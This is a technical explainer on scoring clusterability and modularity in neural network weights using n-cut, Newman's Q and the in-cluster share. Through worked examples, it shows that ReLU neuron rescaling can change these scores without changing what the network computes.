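# Measuring modularity in neural network weights and ruling out trivial rescaling

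## Clusters in the weights and the rescaling of ReLU neurons

Researchers call a neural network modular when its neurons form groups with strong connections within each group and weak connections between groups. A network's clusterability is how well it divides into such groups. Several teams have devised ways to score clusterability from the network's weights alone, and some have trained networks to score well. But in a widely used type of network, changing the weights can alter the common scores without changing what the network computes.

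### Neurons, weights and training

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer holds a number of simple units, the neurons. Numbers enter at the input layer (the brightness of each pixel in an image, say), pass through one or more hidden layers and leave at the output layer, which might have one neuron for each kind of object to recognise. A neuron beyond the input layer takes the outputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of the layer before it, multiplies each by a number, the weight of that connection, and adds up the results together with a constant of its own, the bias:

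$$z = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$$

A weight of zero means no connection, and a large weight, whether positive or negative, means a strong one. The weights between two neighbouring layers form a weight matrix, with one row for each receiving neuron and one column for each sending neuron.

In a ReLU network, every hidden neuron then applies the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Without a nonlinearity like this, a stack of layers could compute no more than a single layer can. Output neurons usually pass on the sum itself.

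During training, an optimiser adjusts all the weights and biases in many small steps to lower the training loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. A regulariser is an extra term in the loss that encourages some property besides accuracy. A common one is the sum of the squares of all the weights, which pushes them towards small values. A modularity penalty is a regulariser that encourages a better clusterability score.

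### Two claims about modules

Interest in modules comes mostly from interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network produces its outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the aim as decomposing a network and studying its parts in isolation, and explains that single neurons make poor parts because they often respond to several different kinds of feature. Modules would be better parts because, as *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) argues, an analyst could work out what each one does and then combine the answers to explain the whole network. *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) points out that techniques such as pruning, which removes connections that a task does not need, also become more tractable on a small component. It adds that the modules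 must hardly interact, since otherwise nobody can study one without the rest.

All of this assumes that the groups do different jobs, but a score computed from the weights is not evidence of that by itself. Filan and colleagues use a definition that depends only on the learned weights, not on the data or on how any neuron responds to an input. Here, a cluster is a group of neurons picked out by some partition of the network, whatever the group does, and a functional module is a cluster that an intervention has shown to do a distinct part of the network's work. The usual intervention is ablation, which means removing the group, typically by setting its outputs to zero, and measuring what the network can no longer do.

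Neuroscientists use a demanding version of this test called double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one function but spares another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) apply it to artificial networks in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*.

Clusters without functional modules are easy to produce. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built a small network from two blocks of 25 neurons, gave each block its own image of a handwritten digit, and allowed only a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between the blocks. The task was nearly ideal for a division of labour, because each block had to recognise its own digit and needed only about one bit of information from the other, namely whether the two digits had the same parity. The standard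 measure of structural modularity for this design is $Q = (1-p)/(2(1+p))$, which cannot exceed 0.5. Even when $Q$ was above 0.4, which means fewer than one in nine of the possible cross-connections were present, the blocks specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only as $Q$ came close to its maximum. Béna and Goodman present this as a toy network, but it is enough to show that clusters do not in general imply separate jobs.

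Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) warn more directly about penalties in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*. They report that a clusterability penalty concentrates the weights inside the chosen groups, but lowers accuracy and fails to give the groups meaningful roles. Their account of the penalty is not neutral, because they are arguing for a rival method that routes each input to a single group of neurons, but it agrees with what Béna and Goodman found by other means.

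A poor clusterability score also does not show that a network has no functional modules. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks (networks that feed their own state back in at each time step) on eleven cognitive tasks, using a smooth activation function, tanh, instead of ReLU. For two tasks with no computation in common, removing groups of neurons gave a score of 0.00 on their index of double dissociation. When they removed directions in the space of activity, each a mixture of many neurons, the index reached 0.47. The two tasks did have separate machinery, but it was spread across neurons that took part in both. A poor clusterability score can therefore mean either that a network has no functional modules or that its modules are not groups of neurons.

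### Neuron rescaling

Clusters in a ReLU network's weights pose a problem before we can ask what they do, because neuron rescaling changes the weights but leaves the network's function exactly the same. Rescaling multiplies the incoming weights and bias of any hidden neuron by a positive constant $c$, and its outgoing weights by $1/c$.

The proof rests on one fact about ReLU: for $c > 0$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. If $z$ is positive, both sides equal $cz$; if not, both are zero. Write $w$ for the neuron's incoming weights, $b$ for its bias and $v$ for one of its outgoing weights. Then

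$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w\cdot x + c\,b) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x + b)$$

$$\frac{v}{c}\cdot c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x + b) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x + b)$$

The neuron's output grows by a factor of $c$ and the outgoing weight shrinks by the same factor, so the next layer receives the same number as before. This holds for every input, including inputs unlike the training data.

The bias has to be scaled along with the incoming weights, because otherwise the sum inside the ReLU is no longer $c$ times the old one. The factor $c$ also has to be positive, because with $c = -1$ and $z = 1$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)$ is 0 but $c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $-1$. The argument relies only on $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for positive $c$, so it applies to any activation function with this property, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*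 (2026) states in general form. One example is leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. The argument does not apply to tanh, because doubling tanh's input does not double its output.

Each hidden neuron has its own positive constant, which can be chosen independently of the others. Input and output neurons have none, because the data fix the inputs and the task fixes the desired outputs. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls the set of all weight settings that a given network can reach by this rescaling its "scale orbit". All of these settings compute the same function.

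One network that Filan and colleagues study has four hidden layers of 256 neurons and reads images of 28 by 28 pixels. It has about 400,000 weights but only 1,024 rescaling constants, one for each hidden neuron. Every weight connects to at least one hidden neuron, so rescaling can change all of them. If neuron $i$ has constant $c_i$ and neuron $j$ in the next layer has constant $c_j$, the weight from $i$ to $j$ is multiplied by $c_j/c_i$.

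Rescaling multiplies weights by positive factors, which cannot flip a weight's sign or make a non-zero weight zero, so it never adds or removes a connection. It also cannot shrink every weight at once, because the factors cancel along any path from an input to an output. If one weight on a path gets smaller, another must get larger. But rescaling can change how strength is distributed among the connections, and clusterability scores depend on that strength.

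### Why swapping neurons is harmless and rescaling is not

Reordering the neurons within a hidden layer of a ReLU network also doesn't change what the network computes, provided that each neuron keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. This is true for any activation function. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) traces the observation about reordering to Sussmann in 1992 and the one about rescaling to Neyshabur and colleagues.

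Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, give an example small enough to check by eye. One hidden neuron reads the first input with weight 1 and feeds the first output with weight 3. The other reads the second input with weight 2 and feeds the second output with weight 1. The outputs are $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. Now swap the two hidden neurons. Both weight matrices look different on the page:

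$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\ \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{become}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\ \begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Swapping the two neurons changes only their positions in the network's graph, though. Every edge keeps its weight, so a score computed from the graph stays the same as long as each neuron keeps its cluster label when it moves.

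Rescaling the original network gives a different result. If $c = 1/2$ for the second hidden neuron, its incoming weight falls from 2 to 1 and its outgoing weight rises from 1 to 2. The outputs are still $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, but two of the lines have changed thickness. No relabelling of the dots will undo that, and a score based on thickness will generally change. Rescaling is also continuous. A layer has a finite number of orderings, whereas $c$ can vary smoothly, for example from 1 to 1.01, which is the kind of change an optimiser makes.

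Other changes also preserve a network's function. *Not all solutions are created equal* lists two: inserting a neuron with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, and duplicating a neuron while giving each copy half the outgoing weight. Either could also change a modularity score, but both require a spare neuron, whereas rescaling can be applied to every hidden neuron of every ReLU network at every step of training.

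### What a penalty will do with this freedom

Filan and colleagues describe the resulting problem in an appendix to their 2021 paper. Their clustering algorithm searches for a partition that cuts light connections and keeps heavy ones intact, and their score, the n-cut, is low when it finds one. Such a partition is easier to find when more weights are close to zero. A penalty on the n-cut will therefore push the network towards rescalings that produce many near-zero weights, but these rescalings do not make it "any more modular in any real sense". The same worry applies to Golechha and colleagues' score, the in-cluster share, which is the fraction of a matrix's summed squared weights that falls inside clusters.

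Gradient descent could plausibly lower a modularity penalty by rescaling neurons before it changes which neurons depend on which. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) describes the rescaling directions as flat, meaning that the loss stays constant along them while the sizes of the weights can vary without limit. Rescaling can therefore lower the penalty without changing the accuracy part of the loss, whereas rearranging the dependencies between neurons may well reduce accuracy, at least for a while.

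The argument does not establish how large the improvement from rescaling alone is in practice, and the appendix does not measure it. Filan and colleagues prevented it in their own training runs by resetting each neuron's scale after every step. Even two networks trained without a modularity penalty can differ in how their neurons are scaled, because of their starting weights or an ordinary regulariser on weight size, and this may account for part of any difference between their scores.

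### A network with no modules in it

A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and two outputs is small enough to work through by hand. In each layer, one neuron is labeled a and the other b. Every neuron connects to both neurons in the next layer with weight 1, and there are no biases. The network therefore has twelve weights in three matrices, and four hidden neurons with one rescaling constant each.

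In this network, both neurons of the first hidden layer compute $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_a + x_b)$, both neurons of the second compute $2r$, and both outputs are $4r$. Neurons a and b compute the same thing in every layer, so there is no division of labour between them, and any score that seems to show one is measuring something else.

If we rescale neuron a of the first hidden layer with $c = 10$, its two incoming weights become 10 and its two outgoing weights become 0.1. The neuron now outputs $10r$ instead of $r$, but each neuron of the second layer still receives $0.1 \cdot 10r + r = 2r$, and both network outputs are still $4r$. The weights no longer look alike, because the largest is now a hundred times the smallest.

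The four rescaling constants are $c_a$ and $c_b$ for the first hidden layer and $d_a$ and $d_b$ for the second. The weights into first-layer neuron $i$ become $c_i$, the weight from first-layer neuron $i$ to second-layer neuron $j$ becomes $d_j/c_i$, and the weights out of second-layer neuron $j$ become $1/d_j$. For any positive values of these constants, the network computes $4r$ at both outputs.

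Researchers who want to use a score as evidence that a network has modules need to run several checks in order. They first choose a score and test how much rescaling alone can change it. They then switch to a version of the score that rescaling cannot change, or a version of the network in which the scaling is fixed, and compare the resulting value with those of shuffled and untrained networks to see whether it is unusual. It makes sense to train with a modularity penalty, and to ablate the resulting clusters to see whether they have separate functions, only after these steps. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, need modified versions of most of these checks.

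## Turning a network into a graph and scoring its clusters

A clusterability score depends on how the weights are converted into a graph, which algorithm divides the graph into clusters, and which formula is used to score the division. Researchers have differed on all three choices, so "modularity" may refer to different quantities in different papers.

### From weights to a graph

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by lines, called edges. In a weighted graph, each edge also has a number, called its weight. Filan and colleagues make every neuron a vertex, including the input pixels and the outputs. They join neurons in adjacent layers with edges, and each edge's weight is the absolute value of the network weight between the two neurons. In the adjacency matrix $A$, the entry $A_{ij}$ is the edge weight between neurons $i$ and $j$, or zero if no edge joins them.

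Turning the network into a graph discards the direction of its connections, the signs of its weights (−2 counts the same as 2), and its biases. Filan and colleagues also leave out any neuron that pruning has cut off from all the others, since it no longer plays a part in the network.

Convolutional networks need a different method because they reuse the same small grids of weights at every position in the image. Each convolutional layer consists of channels, which are maps of where some pattern occurs. A separate grid, a slice of the layer's filter, connects each input channel to each output channel. Filan and colleagues make the channels the vertices and weight the edge between two channels by the $L_1$ norm of the slice connecting them, which is the sum of the absolute values in the grid. The $L_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of squares) gave much the same results. The graph omits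 the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end, so the score covers only the layers in between.

Many of these networks also use batch normalisation, which divides each channel's values by their standard deviation $\sigma$ and multiplies them by a learned factor $\gamma$. A stored weight $w$ then acts like a weight of $w\gamma/\sigma$. Filan and colleagues apply both factors to the weights before they build the graph, so that its edges reflect the weights the network effectively uses.

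*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) uses a different construction that works one layer at a time. It scales each neuron's incoming weights to unit length, takes absolute values, and groups neurons in the layer that draw on similar inputs. The scaling removes part of the freedom to rescale neurons, which the graph of Filan and colleagues leaves in place.

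The small network from the previous section becomes a graph with eight vertices and twelve edges of weight 1. Each input and each output has two edges, and each hidden neuron has four.

### Finding a partition

Trying every possible partition is hopeless for a network of any size, and finding the one with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always succeeds. Filan and colleagues use an approximation called normalised spectral clustering, due to Shi and Malik. Von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, sets out the steps:

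1. Add up the edge weights at each neuron to get its degree, $d_i = \sum_j A_{ij}$, and place the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix $D$.
2. Compute the graph Laplacian $L = D - A$ and normalise it: $L_{\text{norm}} = D^{-1}L$.
3. Find the first $k$ eigenvectors of $L_{\text{norm}}$, where $k$ is the number of clusters wanted. These are the vectors $u$ with $L_{\text{norm}}u = \lambda u$ that have the smallest eigenvalues $\lambda$. Each one holds one number per neuron.
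4. Treat each neuron's $k$ numbers as its coordinates, so that every neuron becomes a point in $k$-dimensional space.
5. Group the points with k-means, which places $k$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

The Laplacian is useful because of an identity that holds for any vector $f$ with one number per neuron:

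$$f^{\top}Lf = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}(f_i - f_j)^2$$

The right-hand side is small when strongly connected neurons have similar numbers. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues have this property, so strongly connected neurons end up close together in step 4 and k-means can separate the groups easily. Von Luxburg proves that, in the extreme case, the eigenvalue 0 occurs exactly once for every part of the graph that has no connection to the rest.

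*Consistency of spectral clustering* (2008) argues against simplifying step 2 by skipping the normalisation. It shows that, as the number of data points grows, normalised clustering converges under very general conditions, but unnormalised clustering converges only under conditions that may well fail in practice. This result supports normalising here only indirectly, because it applies to points drawn at random from a distribution, and a network's neurons are not such a sample.

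The equation $L_{\text{norm}}u = \lambda u$ means that the weighted average of the numbers at a neuron's neighbours equals $1-\lambda$ times the neuron's own number. A constant vector satisfies this with $\lambda = 0$ but does not distinguish between neurons, so with $k = 2$ the clusters depend only on the second eigenvector. In the small network with all weights equal to 1, this eigenvector has $\lambda = 0.5$ and entries 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1 for the four layers, the same for neurons a and b. An input neuron has the number 1 and its neighbours average 0.5, while a first-layer neuron has 0.5 and its neighbours average $(1 - 0.5)/2 = 0.25$. In both cases the average is half the neuron's own number, as the equation requires. K-means then splits the network by depth, with the inputs and the first hidden layer in one cluster and all later layers in the other.

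Now suppose every connection between an a and a b has weight 0.1 instead of 1. The new network has different outputs and is not a rescaled copy of the old one. Its second eigenvector is 1 for every a and −1 for every b. The weighted average of these values over the neighbours of an a is $(1 - 0.1)/1.1 = 0.82$, so $\lambda = 0.18$. K-means now separates the a neurons from the b neurons.

K-means starts from random centres, so different runs can produce different clusters. For large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Filan and colleagues found the clustering less stable and raised the number of random starts from 10 to 100.

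### N-cut

The volume of a cluster $X$, written $\text{vol}(X)$, is the sum of its neurons' degrees. An edge inside the cluster counts twice, once at each end, and an edge that leaves it counts once. If $W(X, \bar{X})$ is the total weight of the edges leaving $X$, then

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier, since-replaced version of the same research, notes that this is twice the standard definition. Numbers from different papers may therefore need converting before they can be compared.

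Filan and colleagues interpret n-cut as a probability. Suppose we pick one of the $k$ clusters uniformly at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to its neurons with probability proportional to the edge's weight. The probability that this edge leaves the cluster is the n-cut divided by $k$. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) credits Meilă and Shi with another interpretation for two clusters. If a random walk moves from neuron to neuron, following heavier edges more often, n-cut is the probability of stepping from the first cluster to the second plus the probability of stepping from the second to the first.

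In the small network with all weights at 1, six of the twelve edges join an a to a b. Each cluster in the a/b split has volume 12 and 6 units of weight leaving it, so n-cut is $6/12 + 6/12 = 1.0$. The split by depth cuts only the four edges of the middle matrix, and its two clusters also have volume 12 each, so n-cut is $4/12 + 4/12 = 0.67$. The split by depth scores better because its n-cut is lower, even though it reflects only the order of the layers.

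Splitting any layered network by depth can lower its n-cut, because neurons connect only to adjacent layers. A cut between two layers severs only one weight matrix, whereas a cut along the length of the network passes through all of them. In the 2020 paper, untrained networks divided into four clusters had n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45. If all edges were equally heavy and each cluster contained a quarter of every layer, three quarters of each cluster's edge weight would leave it and n-cut would be 3. Splits by depth probably explain much of the gap, although the paper does not examine this. Counting how many neurons each cluster has in each layer would reveal such splits.

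With cross-connections of 0.1, each cluster in the a/b split has a volume of 6.6 and 0.6 units of weight leaving it, so n-cut falls to $2 \times 0.6/6.6 = 0.18$. The split by depth still scores 0.67, so the division that an observer would want has the lower n-cut.

The algorithm does not always find the partition with the lowest n-cut. If the cross-connections are 0.4, the a/b split has an n-cut of $2 \times 2.4/8.4 = 0.57$, which is better than the depth split's 0.67. But the eigenvector that separates a from b has eigenvalue 0.57, and the one that follows depth has 0.5. With $k = 2$ the algorithm uses the eigenvector with the smaller eigenvalue, so it returns the worse partition. This happens because an eigenvector can give neurons intermediate values such as 0.5, while a partition has to put each neuron wholly in one cluster. *Community detection in graphs* describes the relation between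 the approximate problem and the original one as still unclear. A reported n-cut is therefore the score of the partition the algorithm found, and a better partition may exist.

N-cut can also be close to zero because a few neurons are disconnected from the rest of the network. Dividing by volume usually penalises small clusters. A cluster of one neuron adds a full 1 to the sum, because all its edges leave the cluster. But two neurons connected only to each other add 0, however weak their link. Filan and colleagues occasionally saw near-zero n-cuts after training with a penalty on squared weights, apparently because small groups of neurons had become disconnected. They retrained until the n-cut was well above zero, because they judged that the low values did not describe the bulk of the network. That is reasonable, but it discards runs according to their result. Reporting the volume of each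 cluster would expose the problem without discarding runs.

### How many clusters

N-cut rises with the number of clusters, $k$, so its raw value is hard to interpret without knowing $k$. Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST images of handwritten digits and pruned them. The average n-cut was 2.00 with 4 clusters, 4.56 with 7 and 7.14 with 10. Dividing by $k$ gives the chance that an edge leaves its cluster, which is 0.50, 0.65 and 0.71 respectively. These figures are still not directly comparable, because clusters of equal size chosen without regard to structure would give $(k-1)/k$, or 0.75, 0.86 and 0.90.

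Filan and colleagues use 12 clusters in their main experiments. The 2020 paper used 4, partly to save computation and partly to avoid too simple a division. To see whether the choice mattered, they repeated a comparison of pruned networks with their shuffled copies, using other numbers of clusters. With 4, 7 and 10 clusters the results agreed with those for 12, and nearly every network was more clusterable than all of its copies. With 2 clusters, no network was significantly clusterable. They conjecture that their findings hold for any number of clusters $k$ that is neither very small nor close to the number of neurons.

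They do not explain the failure at $k = 2$, but splits by depth are a plausible cause. The n-cut of a split between whole layers depends only on the total weight in each matrix, and shuffling the weights within a matrix does not change that total. If the algorithm cuts a trained network and its shuffled copies at the same depth, they get the same score, whatever clusters the trained network contains. If this is the cause, a negative result at $k = 2$ is weak evidence that a network lacks clusters.

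### Newman's Q

Choosing $k$ in advance also means that spectral clustering always returns $k$ clusters, whether or not the network has any. In *Modularity and community structure in networks*, Newman (2006) wanted a method that could leave a network undivided. Simply minimising the number of edges between groups fails, he notes, because the best division puts every vertex in one group. Forbidding that solution often leads to one that separates a single vertex from the rest. In his view, a good division has fewer edges between groups than chance would produce.

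His measure, usually called $Q$, compares each edge with its expected value. With $m$ for the total edge weight and $\delta_{ij}$ equal to 1 when $i$ and $j$ share a cluster and 0 otherwise,

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right)\delta_{ij}$$

The term $d_i d_j/2m$ is the weight expected between $i$ and $j$ if edges were placed at random while each vertex kept its degree. Leaving the network undivided gives $Q = 0$. If no division gives a positive $Q$, Newman calls the network indivisible.

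*Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* (2025) summarises a known proof that dividing each cluster's contribution to $Q$ by the cluster's volume gives a score equivalent to n-cut. For a fixed $k$, $Q$ and n-cut therefore differ only in how they treat clusters of unequal volume. When two clusters have equal volumes, as in both splits of the small network, $Q = (1 - \text{n-cut})/2$. The a/b split therefore has $Q = 0$ when all weights are 1 and $Q = 0.41$ when the cross-connections are 0.1.

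The difference matters when some groups of neurons are disconnected from the rest of the network. If a disconnected pair of neurons holds a thousandth of the total volume, splitting it off gives an n-cut of 0, the best possible value, but a $Q$ of only about 0.002. Small fragments are therefore much less likely to produce a misleadingly good $Q$, but a small module that really is separate also raises $Q$ very little.

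A split by depth can still have a positive $Q$ when the network has no structure beyond its layers. In the small network with equal weights, for example, this split has $Q = 0.17$. The random baseline assigns some of the expected weight to pairs of neurons in the same layer or in non-adjacent layers, which a feedforward network never connects. Real edges all run between adjacent layers, so a cluster made of adjacent layers always seems to contain more weight than expected.

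*Neural Sculpting* (Patil, Michael and Dovrolis, 2023) reports a related problem with a modified version of the measure, which it used to decide how many clusters a set of neurons should form. Networks that should have been clustered in opposite ways could produce very similar graphs, and the measure often failed to distinguish them. In a densely connected network, the measure was 0 for every number of clusters.

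### The in-cluster share

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, score one weight matrix at a time. They divide the neurons on each side of the matrix into $k$ clusters, pair the clusters up across the two sides, and compute

$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\,\delta_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is an entry of the weight matrix, and $\delta_{ij}$ is again 1 when neurons $i$ and $j$ belong to the same cluster. $C$ is 1 when no weights connect different clusters. With equal-sized clusters and no structure in the weights, $C$ is about $1/k$.

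Golechha and colleagues prefer $C$ to $Q$ because they see $Q$ as a measure for graphs whose edges are either present or absent, and because its positive and negative terms can cancel when the weights are real numbers. The first objection is overstated, since $Q$ extends easily to weighted graphs. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), for example, defines it with connection strengths in place of counts. They also prefer $C$ because it takes little computation and gradient descent can optimise it directly, which makes it suitable for a training penalty. They square the weights in $C$ because they want large weights to count disproportionately.

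Every layer must contain all $k$ clusters, so splitting the network by depth cannot improve $C$. The table shows the scores for both versions of the small network, with $C$ computed over all three matrices together.

| Cross-connections | Split | N-cut (lower is better) | Q (higher is better) | C (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a/b | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | depth | 0.67 | 0.17 | does not apply |
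| 0.1 | a/b | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | depth | 0.67 | 0.17 | does not apply |

The value of 0.99 comes from $6/(6 + 6 \times 0.01)$, which uses squared weights. In absolute weights, 9% of the connection strength crosses between the clusters ($0.6/6.6 = 0.09$), not the 1% that 0.99 suggests. Squaring makes weak connections count for very little in $C$, even when there are enough of them to matter together. A hundred weights of 0.1 can contribute as much to a neuron's sum as ten weights of 1, but their squares add up to a tenth as much.

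$C$ also depends heavily on how the clusters were chosen. For training, Golechha and colleagues cut each layer into contiguous blocks of equal size. This is harmless in a hidden layer before training starts, because its neurons have no meaningful order yet and the penalty can form clusters in any blocks. But in a network trained without a penalty favoring those blocks, a $C$ near $1/k$ shows only that the arbitrary blocks are not clusters. Other groupings of the same neurons might score far higher.

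To measure ordinary networks, Golechha and colleagues therefore search for clusters using spectral clustering adapted to a single matrix. They normalise the matrix by its row and column sums, take its leading singular vectors (the counterpart of eigenvectors for matrices that need not be symmetric), and run k-means separately on the rows and columns. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they found two clusters with $C = 0.6$, which they describe as substantial interference. They present the results for Pythia-70m, a small language model, as similar. Its $C$ was 0.60 with two clusters, 0.24 with four and 0.12 with eight, compared with chance levels of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.

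Both the chance value and the score in that comparison are somewhat unreliable. The chance value of $1/k$ assumes clusters of equal size, which k-means does not enforce. If two clusters hold 72% and 28% of the neurons on both sides of a matrix, uniform weights already give $0.72^2 + 0.28^2 = 0.60$. A single cluster containing every neuron would score 1. The published pseudocode also has no step that matches each cluster on one side with its partner on the other. If the program has none either, the score could miss real clusters, and values just below chance would be unsurprising. A searched $C$ needs a chance value calculated from its own cluster sizes and a check that the cluster labels correspond across the two sides.

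Golechha and colleagues use four clusters and call the choice arbitrary. They recommend choosing the number of clusters, $k$, to suit the task, possibly after trying several values.

### Neurons that never fire

When applied in this way, N-cut, $Q$ and $C$ depend only on the weights. *Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, Avery and Lucius Bushnaq, 2022), a sequence of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, objects that a weight graph does not record the information that parts of a network exchange, which is what matters. The posts emphasise that the graph omits biases, because a bias can determine whether a ReLU neuron ever activates. A neuron that never activates has no effect on the output, but its edges still count towards the score.

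The small network with cross-connections of 0.1 gives a severe example of this. Suppose that both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and that neuron b of the first hidden layer has a bias of −2. Its incoming weights add up to 1.1, so its sum is always negative and it always outputs zero. The network's outputs then depend only on neuron a of that layer. If $u$ is neuron a's output, the network computes $1.01u$ and $0.2u$, so the supposed two modules are one computation with two differently scaled outputs. The graph has not changed, so n-cut is still 0.18 and $C$ is still 0.99.

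This case is easily fixed by running the network on data and deleting the neurons that never activate. But then the score depends on the data as well as the weights, and the fix doesn't help with subtler cases, such as the posts' example of two connections with large weights whose effects always cancel. The posts still express hope that $Q$ correlates with real modularity in many networks. Their main objection is to using $Q$ as the definition of modularity.

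The graph can also be built from the neurons' activity. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) replaces the weights with a measure of how similar two neurons are, and defines a network's modularity as the highest $Q$ that any partition of the resulting graph can reach. Silent neurons are then no longer mistaken for working parts just because their weights are large. But two neurons can be similar without communicating. CallumMcDougall and his co-authors imagine a network that counts the ducks and the shadows in a picture by two entirely separate routes. Because ducks cast shadows, the two routes would be correlated even though neither sends the other anything.

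They propose setting one group's outputs to values that don't depend on the input and measuring how much the other group responds. When they published the idea, they had checked it only in a thought experiment about coin tosses.

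## How far rescaling alone can move a score

Neuron rescaling can substantially change n-cut, $Q$ and the in-cluster share $C$. The small network with twelve weights of 1 has no division of labour, whereas the a and b neurons are almost separate in the version with cross-connections of 0.1. Yet applying the four rescaling constants to the first network gives it a better n-cut than the second and a $C$ nearly as high.

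### Lowering the n-cut

Suppose we multiply the incoming weights of both first-layer neurons by 10 and divide their outgoing weights by 10. The four weights in the first matrix become 10, the four in the middle matrix become 0.1, and the last four stay at 1. Each first-layer neuron now outputs $10r$, each second-layer neuron still receives $0.1 \cdot 10r + 0.1 \cdot 10r = 2r$, and both network outputs are still $4r$.

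The split by depth cuts only the middle matrix, which now has a total weight of 0.4. The first cluster's volume is $2 \times 40 + 0.4 = 80.4$ and the second's is $2 \times 4 + 0.4 = 8.4$, so

$$\text{n-cut} = \frac{0.4}{80.4} + \frac{0.4}{8.4} = 0.05$$

The network without real clusters scored 0.67 before the rescaling. The network with real clusters scores 0.18, so by this measure the network without them is now clearly more clusterable. Spectral clustering easily finds the split, because the second eigenvector takes the values 1, 0.95, −9.1 and −9.6 on the four layers.

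With a general constant $c$ in place of 10, the n-cut of this split is $1/(2c^2+1) + 1/(2c+1)$, which goes to zero as $c$ grows. The argument doesn't require equal weights. In any ReLU network with at least two hidden layers, rescaling one layer by a large enough constant makes the next weight matrix negligible beside its neighbours, so a cut through that matrix has an n-cut near zero. One hidden layer is not enough, because one side of the cut would contain only inputs or only outputs, and all of their weight would cross the cut. When Filan and colleagues divided their pruned MNIST networks into two clusters, the average n-cut was 0.33. Those networks have four hidden layers, so rescaling could bring the lowest n-cut of each one arbitrarily close to zero without changing any predictions.

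This change affects $Q$ less. It falls only from 0.17 to 0.16, because one cluster now has almost ten times the volume of the other and $Q$ stays low when the volumes are so unequal. But we can rescale the second hidden layer too. If we also divide its incoming weights by 10 and multiply its outgoing weights by 10, the three matrices hold weights of 10, 0.01 and 10. The two volumes are then equal again, the n-cut is 0.001 and $Q$ is 0.50, compared with 0.41 for the network with real clusters.

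### Raising the in-cluster share

A split by depth cannot improve $C$. Multiplying a whole layer by one constant doesn't help either, because it scales every entry of a given matrix by the same factor, which cancels. To change $C$, we have to treat neurons in the same layer differently.

Take neuron a of the first hidden layer, divide its incoming weights by 10 and multiply its outgoing weights by 10. Then take neuron a of the second hidden layer, multiply its incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The weight between these two neurons has gained a factor of 10 twice, and the middle matrix is now

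$$\begin{pmatrix}100 & 10\\ 10 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \frac{100^2 + 1^2}{100^2 + 10^2 + 10^2 + 1^2} = \frac{10001}{10201} = 0.98$$

Rescaling by a factor of 10 raises $C$ for the middle matrix from 0.5 to 0.98, while $C$ for each of the two outer matrices stays at exactly 0.5. Computed over all three matrices together, as in the earlier comparison of scores, $C$ is also 0.98, because the middle matrix now contains nearly all the squared weight. Averaging the three separate values would give 0.66. For a general factor $t$, $C$ for the middle matrix is $(t^4+1)/(t^2+1)^2$, which tends to 1 as $t$ grows.

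The rescaling doesn't change how much each connection contributes to the network's outputs. First-layer neuron a now outputs $0.1r$ and neuron b outputs $r$, so second-layer neuron a receives $100 \times 0.1r = 10r$ from a and $10 \times r = 10r$ from b. Half its input still comes from the other cluster. Deleting the two cross-cluster weights of the middle matrix lowers both network outputs from $4r$ to $2r$, whether we delete them before or after the rescaling. But the rescaling reduces these two weights' share of the matrix's squared weight from 50% to 2%.

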